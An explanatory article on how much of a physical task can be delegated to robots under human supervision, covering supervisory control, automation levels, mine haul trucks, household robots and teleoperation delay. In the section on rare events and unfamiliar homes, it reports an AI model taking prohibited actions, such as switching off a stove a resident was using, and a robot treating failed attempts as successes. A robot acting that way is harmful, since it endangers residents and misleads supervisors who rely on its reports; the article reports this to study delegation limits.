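# Which physical tasks can be delegated to robots under human supervision

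## Teleoperation, supervisory control and the steps between them

In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot's movements continuously. In supervisory control, a person monitors the robot and occasionally gives it goals or instructions, while a computer on the robot controls its movements. Engineers have built robots that work in each of these ways, and many that fall between them, for nuclear plants, the sea floor, operating theatres and other planets. How much of a job a person can delegate depends on the robot, but also heavily on the job.

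*Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, traces the field to the 1940s and 1950s, when Raymond Goertz built manipulators that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. His first machines had an on–off switch for each motor and were slow and awkward to use. He then connected two arms with gears and cables, so that the far arm copied the operator's hand movements and the operator could feel the forces it met. Electrical coupling later removed the limit on distance, but operating over long distances introduced delay. In 1967 Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, proposed supervisory control as a way to deal with delay in deep space. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* adds that supervisory control had advantages even without delay, because a machine at the site can react to a slipping object sooner than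 a distant operator can.

### One valve, closed in four ways

Suppose a pipe is leaking in a contaminated room and someone has to close a valve by turning its hand-wheel. A tracked robot at the door has an arm, a camera and a force sensor in its wrist. Any method of control must repeatedly compare the gripper's position with its intended position and correct the difference until the valve is shut. Engineers call this closing the control loop.

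Under teleoperation, the operator does nearly all of the perceiving, deciding and controlling. She finds the wheel in the camera picture and moves a joystick or a replica arm until the gripper meets the rim. She then turns the wheel a little at a time and judges when the valve has seated from the picture or from forces that the replica arm passes back to her hand. The motors may run a small control loop of their own to hold the position she commands. Robin Murphy (2019) still counts this as manual control in *Telesystems*, the lecture slides for her textbook on AI robotics, and gives the example of a drone that steadies itself in flight.

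In shared control, the person and the robot control the same movement at the same time. The operator still steers the gripper towards the wheel, while software on the robot keeps the wrist square to it and eases off when the force sensor registers too hard a push. She decides where the gripper goes based on what she sees, and the robot makes corrections based on the contact it senses. Both close the control loop, since the arm's motion combines her command with the robot's correction. According to Murphy, the person typically deliberates while the robot handles the quick reactions. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a proposed system for surgery on a beating heart, which senses the heart's motion and adds it to the surgeon's commands so that the surgeon can work as if the heart were still.

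In traded control, the operator and the robot take turns. The operator drives to the valve, sets the gripper on the rim by hand, and presses a button to start a stored routine. The robot's sensors and computer then take over perception and closed-loop control from her, turning the wheel until the resistance rises. This programmed stopping rule ends the routine and returns control of the arm to her. The robot's arm has moved during the routine while her replica arm has stayed still, so the two no longer match. Niemeyer and colleagues give three ways to handle any such reconnection: the system drives one or both arms to a common position, someone moves one arm until it matches the other, or the system keeps the difference as a fixed offset.

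Under supervisory control, the operator marks the valve in the camera image, tells the robot to close it and sets the limits for the task. The robot plans its reach, grips and turns the valve, checks the force and reports back. Its computer chooses the motions and adjusts them using sensor feedback, so the operator only needs to perceive enough to know that this is the right valve and that the work is going as it should.

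Remote assistance is similar to this last arrangement. A person answers a robot's question or proposes a path, and the robot keeps control of its movement. If two rusty wheels look alike and the software cannot tell which one to turn, it can send pictures of both and wait for the operator to pick one. In a take-over, however, the supervisor switches from watching the robot to controlling it directly.

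Writers define these terms differently. Murphy uses "human supervisory control" for the whole range, including manual control. *Space Telerobotics* (Fong, Zumbado and colleagues, 2013), a survey of robots in space, places manual control and supervisory control at opposite ends of a sliding scale. The narrower usage, which excludes manual control, is more helpful here because it draws attention to who closes the control loop. Niemeyer and colleagues note that control systems in practice often include parts of all the strategies.

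### What the supervisor does

Sheridan defines supervisory control as human operators "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity fit the "continually receiving" part only loosely, since their controllers sent a sequence of commands each day and later received recorded data, but Fong and colleagues treat them as a standard case. Sheridan also notes that the subordinate machine need not be remote.

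The definition is modeled on a supervisor with human staff. Sheridan came to divide the supervisor's work into five jobs: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. For the valve, planning means deciding which wheel to turn, which way to turn it, how hard the robot may pull before it risks breaking the stem, and what should happen if the wheel sticks.

Teaching turns the plan into instructions that a computer can execute. *Superman*, by Brooks and Sheridan, describes a system that Thurston Brooks built at MIT in the late 1970s with undersea work in mind. One of its programs needed only a few instructions to remove a nut from a bolt. The operator first placed the gripper on the nut by hand and stored that position. The program then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled back slightly. If the arm met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the gripper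 let go, returned to its starting position and turned the nut again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program stopped. The system stored every later position relative to the first, so the same program worked on a nut in another place or at another angle. Brooks and Sheridan include opening and shutting valves among tasks of this kind, because the programmer knows the turning motion in advance but not where the valve will be.

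Monitoring takes up most of the operator's time and is harder than it looks. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", conditions under which people tend to lose track of what the machine is doing. Intervening ranges from making a small correction to taking over. In the MIT system, the operator could interrupt a running program by pressing a stop button or pulling on the control stick, and Brooks gave the system a separate take-over state to resolve the mismatch between the two arms before manual control resumed. The last step in the cycle is learning. An operator who has found that this type of wheel sticks on its first quarter-turn will set a different force limit next time.

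Brooks and Sheridan end their own list with a different item, trust, meaning that the supervisor has to rely on the subordinate to act as directed. Trust is an odd thing to call a job, but it belongs on the list because an operator who does not trust the routine will follow every turn of the wheel with a hand on the stop button, so delegating the task saves her little work.

### Ten levels of automation

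Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced the choice between manual and automatic with a scale of ten levels. In slightly shortened form:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of turning it over to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
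4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and determines whether the person should hear of it.
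10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all, does it if so, and determines whether the person should hear of it.

The scale measures who has authority over decisions, including who proposes an action, who chooses it, who can veto it and who is told about it. It does not measure how long the arrangement lasts or how much work it covers. A gripper that closes on a wheel by itself for three seconds and a rover that drives by itself all afternoon could both be at level 7, though the rover has taken over far more. That quantity is better called the degree of delegation, meaning how large a piece of the task the robot carries out, and for how long, before a person must decide something.

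A single level rarely fits a whole robot, because a job contains many decisions that differ in difficulty and in how much harm a mistake could do. In the valve example, the decision to close the valve may stay at level 1 because it affects the rest of the plant. Finding the valve could run at level 3, with the software outlining the most likely wheel and the operator free to choose another. The grip could run at level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and the drive across an empty floor at level 6. Keeping the arm steady against its own weight runs at about level 8, because the operator doesn't need reports on it.

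Existing machines show the same mixture. Spelt and Jones describe a new control system for the Andros robot, which electric utilities, the armed forces and police used for hazardous work. The developers automated components of the robot's tasks and improved the display of its position to reduce the operator's workload, but kept the operator at the centre of the system. In the mid-1990s, Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle crossed the United States and drove itself for about 98 percent of the way. Murphy says the people on board and the vehicle traded control at places such as interstate entrances and exits and shared it on other stretches, so she thinks it reasonable to call the trip autonomous but not fully autonomous.

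For the same reason, levels defined for one field do not apply well to another. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) warns that levels drawn up for cars do not transfer directly to ships, which operate in quite different surroundings. Sheridan goes further, arguing that there is no general solution to the problem of what to control manually and what to leave to the computer, and that people probably have to decide in each new context. Several frameworks can help with this choice, but all of them start from a description of the task.

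### When a remotely operated system suits a task

Murphy lists six conditions under which remotely operated systems fit best. Asking whether each would change if a better robot were put in the same room shows what kind of condition it is.

The task should be unstructured and not repetitive. Repairing a leaking pipe in an emergency qualifies, and it will remain a non-repetitive task however much robots improve. Repetition affects cost as well as difficulty. Sheridan points out that some tasks in space are one of a kind, so a dedicated automatic device for them would be too heavy and expensive.

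Murphy's next condition is that people cannot engineer the workspace to suit industrial manipulators. A factory can bolt down a fixture that holds each part at the same spot and angle, but nobody can enter the contaminated room beforehand to do the same for the valve.

Key portions of the task should also require dexterous manipulation, especially hand–eye coordination, though not continuously. The robot needs this dexterity to grip the wheel, for example, but not to cross the floor. The limit probably reflects the strain on the operator, since Murphy lists cognitive fatigue among the recurring problems of remote control. It also leaves parts of the job that the operator might hand over to the robot.

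Another condition is that key portions of the task should require someone to recognise objects or understand the situation, for instance to tell one valve from its neighbours or notice new steam. This condition passes the test less clearly than the others. The need for recognition is part of the task, but it is a reason to involve a person only while people recognise things better than software does, and that reason weakens as the software improves. Murphy's starting point in 2019 was that AI was "not so good at converting sensor data into symbols".

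The communication link needs enough bandwidth and a short enough delay for the operator's display. Both depend mostly on the surroundings, such as the walls of the building or the distance to Mars, and changing the robot's arm does not improve them. At the demanding end, according to Fong and colleagues, direct control with force feedback and live high-resolution stereo video requires a delay of at most 25 milliseconds (presumably round-trip, as in the rest of their discussion) and at least 3 megabits per second. A designer can lower the requirements by using ordinary video, and an operator on a slow link can make a small move and wait for the picture to catch up.

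Finally, trained people must be available, which depends on the organisation that owns the valve. A plant with no qualified operator on the night shift cannot teleoperate a robot that night, however good the robot is.

### Replacing a person or projecting one

So far, closing the valve has been a job that nobody wants to do in person. If a machine could close it reliably without help, the plant's owner would be satisfied and would not need an operator. Murphy calls such a machine a taskable agent. It replaces a person by taking a task, carrying it out without supervision and returning. Teleoperation is then a workaround, mainly for what the robot fails to perceive, and engineers have good reason to reduce it.

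Murphy's other category is remote presence, in which the robot projects a person into a distant place and the two share the task. In 2001 a surgeon in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, an operation that Niemeyer and colleagues count among the milestones of the field. The purpose was to bring a particular surgeon's skill to a patient across an ocean. Murphy regards teleoperation as the desired end state for this kind of work. Progress means a better connection, and the ideal is what Sheridan calls telepresence, where the operator receives enough information, in a natural enough form, to feel physically present at the site. How seldom the person touches the controls is a poor measure of such a system, because its purpose is to let that person act at a distance.

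The two purposes can occur within one mission. An operator may look around the room to understand what went wrong, and then leave the robot to close the valve. Murphy calls this switch traded control and describes it as "ok, you take it from here". The vocabulary can also blur the distinction. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023) recommends teleoperated robots as "physical avatars" of workers in places such as contaminated areas and chemical plants. The phrase suggests presence, but the paper's reason is that fully autonomous robots were still far from competent, which makes teleoperation a workaround in Murphy's sense. Presence is much closer to being the purpose in the paper's discussion of remote nursing, where a patient is meant to interact with someone through the robot. Anyone deciding how much to delegate should first settle which purpose the task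 serves, because delegating more of it to the robot gains little if the point is to have a person present.

For tasks of the other sort, Murphy's conditions help to decide whether a person should take part. They help less with how much to delegate, because they omit several factors that would matter in the valve room. A weakened pipe may burst before a supervisor can react. A wheel turned too hard can shear off, which no later command can undo. Someone may have tampered with the room to make the robot fail, or the operator may have five other robots to supervise. The degree of delegation that a physical task allows therefore depends on its predictability, the delay on the link, the speed of events, contact and force, hazard, hostile interference, and how often the robot needs help. Predictability comes first because it determines how much people can specify in the robot's instructions before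 the task begins.

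## How predictable the task and its surroundings are

The operator dealing with the leaking pipe knows in advance how a hand-wheel turns, but not where this one is or whether somebody has left a hose across the floor. The more predictable a task is, the less there is for the robot to sense and work out on the spot, or for a person to deal with.

### Task entropy

Brooks and Sheridan's 1979 report on the Superman system reproduces Sheridan's diagram of how automation relates to the predictability of a task. One axis runs from entirely manual work to complete automation. The other, labelled "task entropy", runs from work that people can specify in advance to work that nobody can predict. Supervisory control belongs between the extremes. Sheridan's modest argument for it was that engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and hope that the supervisor will take care of the rest.

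In information theory, entropy measures the average uncertainty about which of several outcomes will occur. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The position of a wheel has an entropy of zero if the wheel is always in the same place, and 3 bits if it is equally likely to be in any of eight places, because three yes-or-no answers are then enough to find it. Sheridan's diagram uses the term more loosely, to rank tasks.

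Some parts of a job can be much more predictable than others. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe a division of labour in which the operator handles the unpredictable parts of a task and the computer carries out the well-defined ones under her supervision.

Entropy is an incomplete guide to what to delegate because it doesn't measure how much harm a rare event can do. If a pallet stands in its usual place 999 times out of 1,000 and blocks the exit once, the entropy is about 0.01 bits, almost the same as for a pallet that never moves, even though the one exception may cause all the damage.

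### Where the target is, and whether it moves

Brooks and Sheridan also sorted manipulation tasks by two independent properties. A task is absolute if people know in advance where the target is relative to the base of the arm, so that the same joint angles always reach it. It is relative if they know what actions to take but not where the target is. For example, someone coming home in the dark can find the switch by the door without looking, but has to search for the lamp on the end table because somebody may have moved it. A task is fixed if the target stays still relative to the arm's base during the work, and moving if it does not.

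| | Fixed during the work | Moving during the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute: position known in advance** | Taking a tool from a rack on the vehicle. The arm needs only its own joint sensors. | Taking a part from a conveyor that delivers it the same way every time. The arm needs its joint sensors and, in practice, a signal for the timing. |
| **Relative: position not known in advance** | Loosening a nut on a wellhead after the submersible has settled on the seabed. The arm needs one measurement of the nut's position before it starts. | Loosening the same nut from a submersible that is drifting. The arm needs that measurement continuously. |

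The two relative tasks need different sensing because of how the computer calculates positions. Superman stores each position relative to the first as a matrix R, which combines a rotation with a displacement. When the operator puts the gripper on a real nut, the joint sensors give a second matrix, S, which places that starting position relative to the vehicle. The computer then calculates each position it must reach as P = S × R. As long as the vehicle stays still, S needs measuring only once. If the vehicle drifts, the computer instead stores the positions relative to the wellhead, as Q, and must repeatedly calculate P(t) = V(t) × Q, where V(t) converts from the wellhead to the vehicle at time t.

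To measure V(t), Brooks and Sheridan proposed a second, jointed linkage that plugs into a socket on the structure, or attaches to it with a magnet, and measures its joint angles. The arm could then correct for the vehicle's drift if it responded faster than the vehicle moved. They imagined crews dropping a fleet of these vehicles overboard, plugging them in and leaving them to work until they finished or ran into trouble. Delegating so much of a task with a moving target depends almost entirely on one sensor, the linkage.

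It also depends on a good first measurement. If the operator holds the gripper slightly askew when she starts a routine for scraping a cylinder, the computer treats the whole cylinder as askew. A two-degree error puts the scraper 17 millimetres out of place half a metre away. Brooks and Sheridan relied on the operator and the linkage to locate targets because they expected image processing to remain too complicated, unreliable and expensive for many years. Machine vision has since changed more than any other part of their scheme.

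### Skills, rules and knowledge

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sorted tasks by the kind of thinking they require, using three categories from Jens Rasmussen and adding a fourth. In skill-based work, a person makes practised movements and corrects them by feedback, such as when holding an aircraft at a steady altitude. In rule-based work, a person recognises the situation and follows the procedure for it, as pilots do when an engine light comes on. In knowledge-based work, no procedure quite fits, so a person must form a plan from their understanding of the situation, as the captain did who decided to land an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. The category Cummings added is expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under widely different conditions. In her account, uncertainty rises through these four categories, and the advantage shifts from computers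 to people as it does.

Skill-based work was the best candidate for automation if sensors could reliably measure the error that needed correcting. Aircraft have such sensors, and autopilots keep a plane steady better than pilots do, partly because people struggle to sustain their attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes. Robotic surgery lacked such sensors, and Cummings wrote that even its most advanced forms were still teleoperation because the tools could not reliably close the control loop. She also thought that following a traffic officer's gestures was extremely difficult for a driverless car because computer vision handled uncertainty poorly.

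She saw rule-based work as a possible candidate, but warned that planning software is brittle because it accounts for only the variables its designers thought to include. She considered knowledge-based reasoning and expertise beyond computers for the time being. She kept this ordering in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man Machine?* (2018).

Recent robots have overtaken part of this account. Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, put a general-purpose AI model in direct control of a robot arm at Apple. They gave it cameras and the ability to write and run code, but no ready-made skills for grasping or placing objects and no demonstrations of the tasks. On a real arm it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, nine for each of twelve tabletop tasks. Two leading policies trained on robot demonstrations succeeded in 49 and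 30. (A policy, in robotics, is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement.)

One task was to put every tool except the hammer into a bin. Another was to cover cubes with cups and then uncover the yellow one from memory. Both require the kind of perception that Cummings thought computers could not yet provide reliably. Some of the robot's solutions also resemble knowledge-based work, including two procedures that nobody had programmed. When a book lay flat with nothing to grip, the robot pushed it to the edge of the table and grasped the overhanging part. When asked to sort brackets by weight, it used a balance scale.

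These trials took place under easy conditions, on a laboratory table, and did not test surgery or traffic gestures. But they separate the difficulty of the reasoning from the uncertainty of the surroundings, which rise together in Cummings's account. They show that a robot can now do some fairly inventive reasoning when its surroundings are predictable.

Its main difficulties were with movement. Most came from collisions with the table, the walls of the bin or the robot's own body, because the software planned motions using simplified shapes and imperfectly calibrated cameras. The general model could clear the resulting errors and try again, but the researchers ended the other policies' trials when such an error stopped the arm, which may explain some of the gap in success. The general model was also slow. Its successful trials took 280 seconds on average, including 211 seconds when the arm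 was waiting for the model to reason. The trained policies averaged 44 and 62 seconds on the trials they completed.

*Body and Soul* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Xiaomi policy that performs household tasks in simulation. In 38 percent of its failures, the policy attempted the right action on the right object but failed physically, on a task it had completed in other trials. For instance, it put a pitcher in a cabinet, and the pitcher tipped over and fell when the gripper let go, although the policy completed that task in 11 of 15 attempts. The policy chose the wrong target in 24 percent of failures and skipped, repeated or rushed a step in 19 percent.

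Cummings's condition about sensors has therefore held up better than her ordering. An autopilot gets a precise reading of its error many times a second, but a gripper releasing a pitcher often has no comparable reading of whether the pitcher will stay upright.

### Making the place predictable: haul trucks in mines

One way to handle uncertainty is to remove it from the workplace. Open-pit mines suit this approach because one company controls the roads, the traffic and the map. There, driverless trucks run between loading and dumping points day and night. Cummings reports that the trucks followed their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, and engineers had to program some variation into the routes.

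The research firm GlobalData counted 3,832 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2025, according to the trade body HVIA. Mining Technology, which uses the same firm's figures, reports that China had 2,090, up from 562 a year earlier, and Australia had 1,024, up from 927. Together they had about four-fifths of the world total. *Komatsu Australia’s AHS milestone* (Bawden, 2025) reports, from the company's own figures, that Komatsu had 500 driverless trucks running in Western Australia by September 2025, having brought them to Australia in 2008.

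People still have plenty to do at these mines. Control-room operators direct the trucks, and HVIA describes field staff who watch them and check the survey lines that guide them. Much of this work consists of keeping the mine as orderly as the control system requires. In its code of practice for this work, Western Australia's regulator asks mines to develop safe work procedures for autonomous equipment and identify the particular risks it brings (WorkSafe WA, 2025). At BHP's coal division in Queensland, where the fleet started in 2020, more than 2,000 employees had trained in automation and data-driven processes by late 2023.

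A workplace arranged for robots must also be predictable to the people who work among them. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a collision between a driverless truck and a water cart at a mine. A control-room operator on a night shift had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but the mine had not put up signs or marked it on the ground. The driver of the water cart, coming the other way, did not know the truck's route and was surprised by the turn.

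WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a fault that the designers had foreseen. A trailer providing wireless coverage failed, and two trucks stopped, as their protocol for lost communications required. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually. As the operators tried to board, both trucks drove forward. The automatic response had worked, but the recovery was dangerous because it brought people into the space that normally separated them from the machines.

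Weather and wear make a site less predictable even where no people are present. Two autonomous trucks collided at the Jimblebar mine, apparently because of road conditions rather than a fault in the control system, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous trucks collide at Jimblebar*. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, a thesis that Pascoe describes as the first study of its kind, compares the causes of incidents at one mine with the experiences of its workers. Case reports like these show how accidents happen, but they don't give a rate per hour or per kilometre to compare with that of trucks that have drivers.

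### Widening what the robot can handle: unfamiliar homes

Nobody can map and put up markers in every home for a robot. The alternative is to train the robot on so many places that a new one is seldom very different from those in its training.

*π0.5* (2025) tested this idea with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into movements. The researchers trained it on about 400 hours of household work by mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. They then tested it in three real homes that were not in its training data, where it put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. It succeeded consistently over ten trials per task, each lasting about two to five minutes. However, the scoring gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink earned about 50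 percent.

A second experiment tested whether training in more locations improved performance. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of training examples equal, and tested them in mock homes. Performance generally improved with more locations. The version trained on 104 did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves, so variety had made up for the lack of local knowledge, but only when the other training data was included. Performance improved more slowly with unfamiliar categories of object than with familiar ones.

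The policy did much worse when the tasks changed more. It succeeded in 30 of the 108 trials at Apple, where the tasks required it to exclude objects, use tools or remember what it could no longer see. *RoboArena* (2025), which compared general-purpose policies in real-world tests, likewise found them more reliable at moving, pushing and opening things than at using tools, handling cloth or following complex instructions.

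In September 2026, the humanoid robot company Figure reported results on household tasks, including handling cloth, which is difficult for robots. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, its robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had received no training. They completed the whole task in 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. These are the company's own figures, but they count only fully completed tasks, and the difference between the two versions suggests that broad experience matters a great deal.

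When Figure needed steady output, its robot worked in a place prepared for it. Market Business News also reports that in a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory in 2025, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours. The factory had added safety barriers and partitions and improved its wireless network for the pilot.

A success rate measured in one home can be a poor predictor of success in another. *HomeLoop* (2026) used simulation to test Gemma, an AI model, on household assistance and safety tasks, first in a main house and then in ten others. Gemma succeeded in 42.0 percent of 174 combinations of home and task, all of which a scripted program could complete. Its results on the same tasks in the main house would have predicted 60.3 percent. Of the 11 tasks Gemma passed in the main house, it failed 9 in at least one other home.

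The kinds of errors also changed. Gemma took no prohibited actions in the main house but took them in 15 episodes elsewhere. In seven of the eight homes where a task was run with a resident cooking, it switched off the stove while the resident was still using it. Testing only in the main house would not have revealed this.

A robot that stays in one home may be able to learn that home's peculiarities. Bagherieh and colleagues gave their general model a memory for notes on its earlier attempts and let it practise 42 two-armed tasks. Its success rate on new layouts rose from 26.4 to 84.1 percent. Attempting each task just once, in sequence, was enough to raise the rate from 26.4 to 57.6 percent, and the notes helped with tasks it had not yet tried. This approach falls between preparing the place and preparing the robot, but in a real home the robot would practise with the owner's belongings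 and might break some.

### A household robot with a person in reserve

1X designed its humanoid robot, NEO, around the difference between familiar and unfamiliar chores. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at the company's headquarters in October 2025, and according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything the robot did. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was guiding those movements too, so better software for understanding the home would not by itself have made the robot quick or steady.

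1X divides the work of its home robot, NEO, by how familiar the task is. SMARTmania reported in November 2026 that the first owners would receive a robot that handles only basic chores by itself, with cooking blocked at the start. For anything it has not learned, such as preparing for a dinner party, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that a task lasting more than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone, and adds that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree also tells customers to expect teleoperation for most tasks. 1X's arrangement is a form of the traded control described earlier, in which control of a whole chore passes from the robot to a person.

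Each session also produces training data, so 1X expects NEO to need less help with a similar chore next time. The arrangement reduces privacy, because the employee sees the home through the robot's cameras. Owners can mark rooms as off limits, but NEO then cannot enter them to clean.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how far the shift has gone. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, predicted that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first. The Journal's visit is the most informative independent evidence in these accounts, but it is now more than a year old. The later articles mostly describe what 1X promises and do not measure what NEO can do alone.

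### Why rare events set the limit

According to *Humanoid robots are coming*, a December 2026 feature in the Hindustan Times, it is much easier to make a robot do a task once than to make it do the same task hundreds of times a day for years. If a robot fails at a fraction q of its tasks and the failures are independent, its chance of completing n tasks in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the 96.3 percent success rate of Apple's tabletop trials, a robot has a 69 percent chance of completing ten tasks in a row. At Figure's 56 percent, it has an 18 percent chance of completing three in a row. To have a 90 percent chance of completing 100 in a row, a robot can fail only about once in 950 tasks.

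A robot's failures are not really independent, as the stove in *HomeLoop* shows. A robot that misreads a kitchen once will probably misread it again. This helps an owner who finds out early, but it also makes a large number of good results in other people's kitchens less reassuring than it seems.

Testing for rare failures takes many trials. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 108 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 2.7 percent, and ruling out rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials. Mine operators can collect that evidence because their trucks repeat similar trips on the same roads under the same rules. Homes differ from one another and change whenever a visitor arrives or somebody moves the furniture, so even thousands of successful chores may be little evidence of how a robot will handle a situation that none of them included.

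Average difficulty is therefore a poor basis for deciding which tasks to delegate. A task that is moderately hard every time may be easy to delegate if it fails often, visibly and without much damage, because the supervisor soon learns when to expect failures. A task that goes smoothly 999 times and then puts the robot next to a pan of hot oil is easier on average but harder to leave unsupervised.

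The supervisor can look away only if the robot detects unfamiliar conditions and stops or asks for help. Some are easy to detect, such as a truck losing its network connection, and designers can program a response in advance. Others produce no signal. In one set of simulated tasks, Bagherieh and colleagues found that their robot ended almost all of its unsuccessful attempts as if it had succeeded. They attribute this mainly to instructions that left out what the test would check, and people who reviewed the attempts often agreed with the robot's interpretation. An owner's instructions also leave things out, and nothing prompts a robot to ask for help when it is confident in its interpretation.

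An owner has to book NEO's remote experts and then give them access, so they can help with a planned event, such as a dinner party next Friday, but not with a sudden problem. If a glass breaks under the robot's feet while it is folding towels, help has to come from someone who is already available and whose commands reach the robot in time.

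## Communication delay between person and robot

A person watching a robot remotely sees what it was doing a moment ago, because the picture takes time to reach her. Her commands also take time to reach the robot. These two one-way delays, plus the time computers spend processing the signals, make up the round-trip delay, which is how long she waits to see the result of a command. On a cable within one building, this delay can be too short to notice. Light takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) gives a delay of five to six seconds if the signals go through relay satellites.

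### Why operators stop and wait

Suppose the operator in the valve room moves the gripper towards the hand-wheel at 5 centimetres per second, over a link with a round-trip delay of 3 seconds. She releases the joystick when the picture shows the gripper at the rim. By the time her command takes effect, the gripper has gone 15 centimetres too far, unless it has hit something. She steers back, releases the joystick when she sees the gripper reach the rim, and overshoots in the other direction.

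The operator can keep the gripper from swinging back and forth past the target by correcting more gently. In a simple model, she moves the gripper at a speed of k times the error she sees. If d is the round-trip delay, the gripper settles on the target only when k × d is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that limit, the swings grow. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, she can move at up to 6.3 centimetres per second for each centimetre of error. With 3 seconds, the limit falls to 0.52, and with 6 seconds to 0.26. A skilled operator can do better than the model by anticipating, but she still has to work more slowly as the delay gets longer.

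Her other option is to stop correcting continuously and use the move-and-wait strategy. She makes a short movement without feedback, which engineers call moving open loop, and then holds still for one round trip. By then the delayed picture shows where the stationary robot actually is, and she can plan the next movement from that. This prevents the swings because she never reacts to an outdated picture, but she spends much of her time waiting.

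Everyone Black tested adopted the strategy, although he had not suggested any technique and they did not know the earlier research. Hambuchen, Bluethmann and colleagues, in *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay*, call it "bump and wait" and report that astronauts used it to berth large payloads with robot arms even when the link had no delay.

### What the waiting costs

Ferrell (1964), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, a doctoral thesis that Sheridan supervised, took up this problem at MIT. In Black's account, Ferrell's operators used a very simple manipulator that could move in two directions and grasp. They moved and waited so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take from the delay, the time it took without delay and the number of open-loop moves it required. The simplest equation that fits this description is:

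T(d) = T(0) + N × d

Here d is the round-trip delay, T(d) and T(0) are the completion times with and without that delay, and N is the number of open-loop moves that end in a wait. A fuller version would add the operator's reaction time after each wait.

Suppose that placing the gripper on the rim of the hand-wheel takes 20 seconds without delay and requires eight moves.

| Round-trip delay | Time spent waiting | Completion time |
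|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 2 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 24 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 48 seconds | 68 seconds |
| About 6 minutes (Mars at its nearest) | 48 minutes | about 48 minutes |
| About 44 minutes (Mars at its farthest) | 5 hours 52 minutes | nearly 6 hours |

The equation is least realistic for the shortest delay, a quarter of a second, because the operator will probably slow down a little and keep moving. With a delay of 3 or 6 seconds, the work is tedious but possible. On Mars, a 20-second movement could take most of a working day, and if the gripper slipped, the operator wouldn't find out for at least three minutes.

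A longer delay also increases the time that precision adds to a task. If the rim were narrower and the operator needed 16 moves, the extra waiting would be 2 seconds at the shortest delay and 48 seconds at a delay of 6 seconds.

### Black's test of precise work

Black wanted to know whether Ferrell's results held for an arm that could move and turn in every direction, as a human hand can. He used a manipulator that copied the operator's arm and hand movements, with its force feedback switched off. The operators sat behind curtains, watched the arm on a television and wore earphones that played noise to mask the sounds of the task. To delay the picture, Black recorded it on one video machine and ran the tape to a second machine, which played it back 3.5 seconds later. The arm responded at once, but the operators saw the result only after 3.5 seconds, which was equivalent to a round-trip delay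 of that length.

Three students, each with four and a half hours of practice, performed three tasks. They stacked one block on another, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had an easier and a harder version. The blocks were 38 or 13 millimetres wide, and the holes left 12.7 or 3.2 millimetres of clearance around a peg 12.7 millimetres thick. Each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without it, which made 360 trials.

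Black separately timed how long the students took to get hold of the object, transport it, and position it in each trial. With the delay, all the tasks took much longer, and positioning took up a larger share of the total. The students crossed open space in a few large moves without much care, but the final alignment required many small moves, each followed by a wait. Completion time rose in proportion to the number of waits, as Ferrell had found.

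Waiting was also difficult because the students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds, and even breathing could shift it enough to spoil a close alignment. They sometimes pressed the gripper so hard against the table that it could not move sideways. Without force feedback, they could not tell that it was stuck, and the problem could last for several cycles of moving and waiting.

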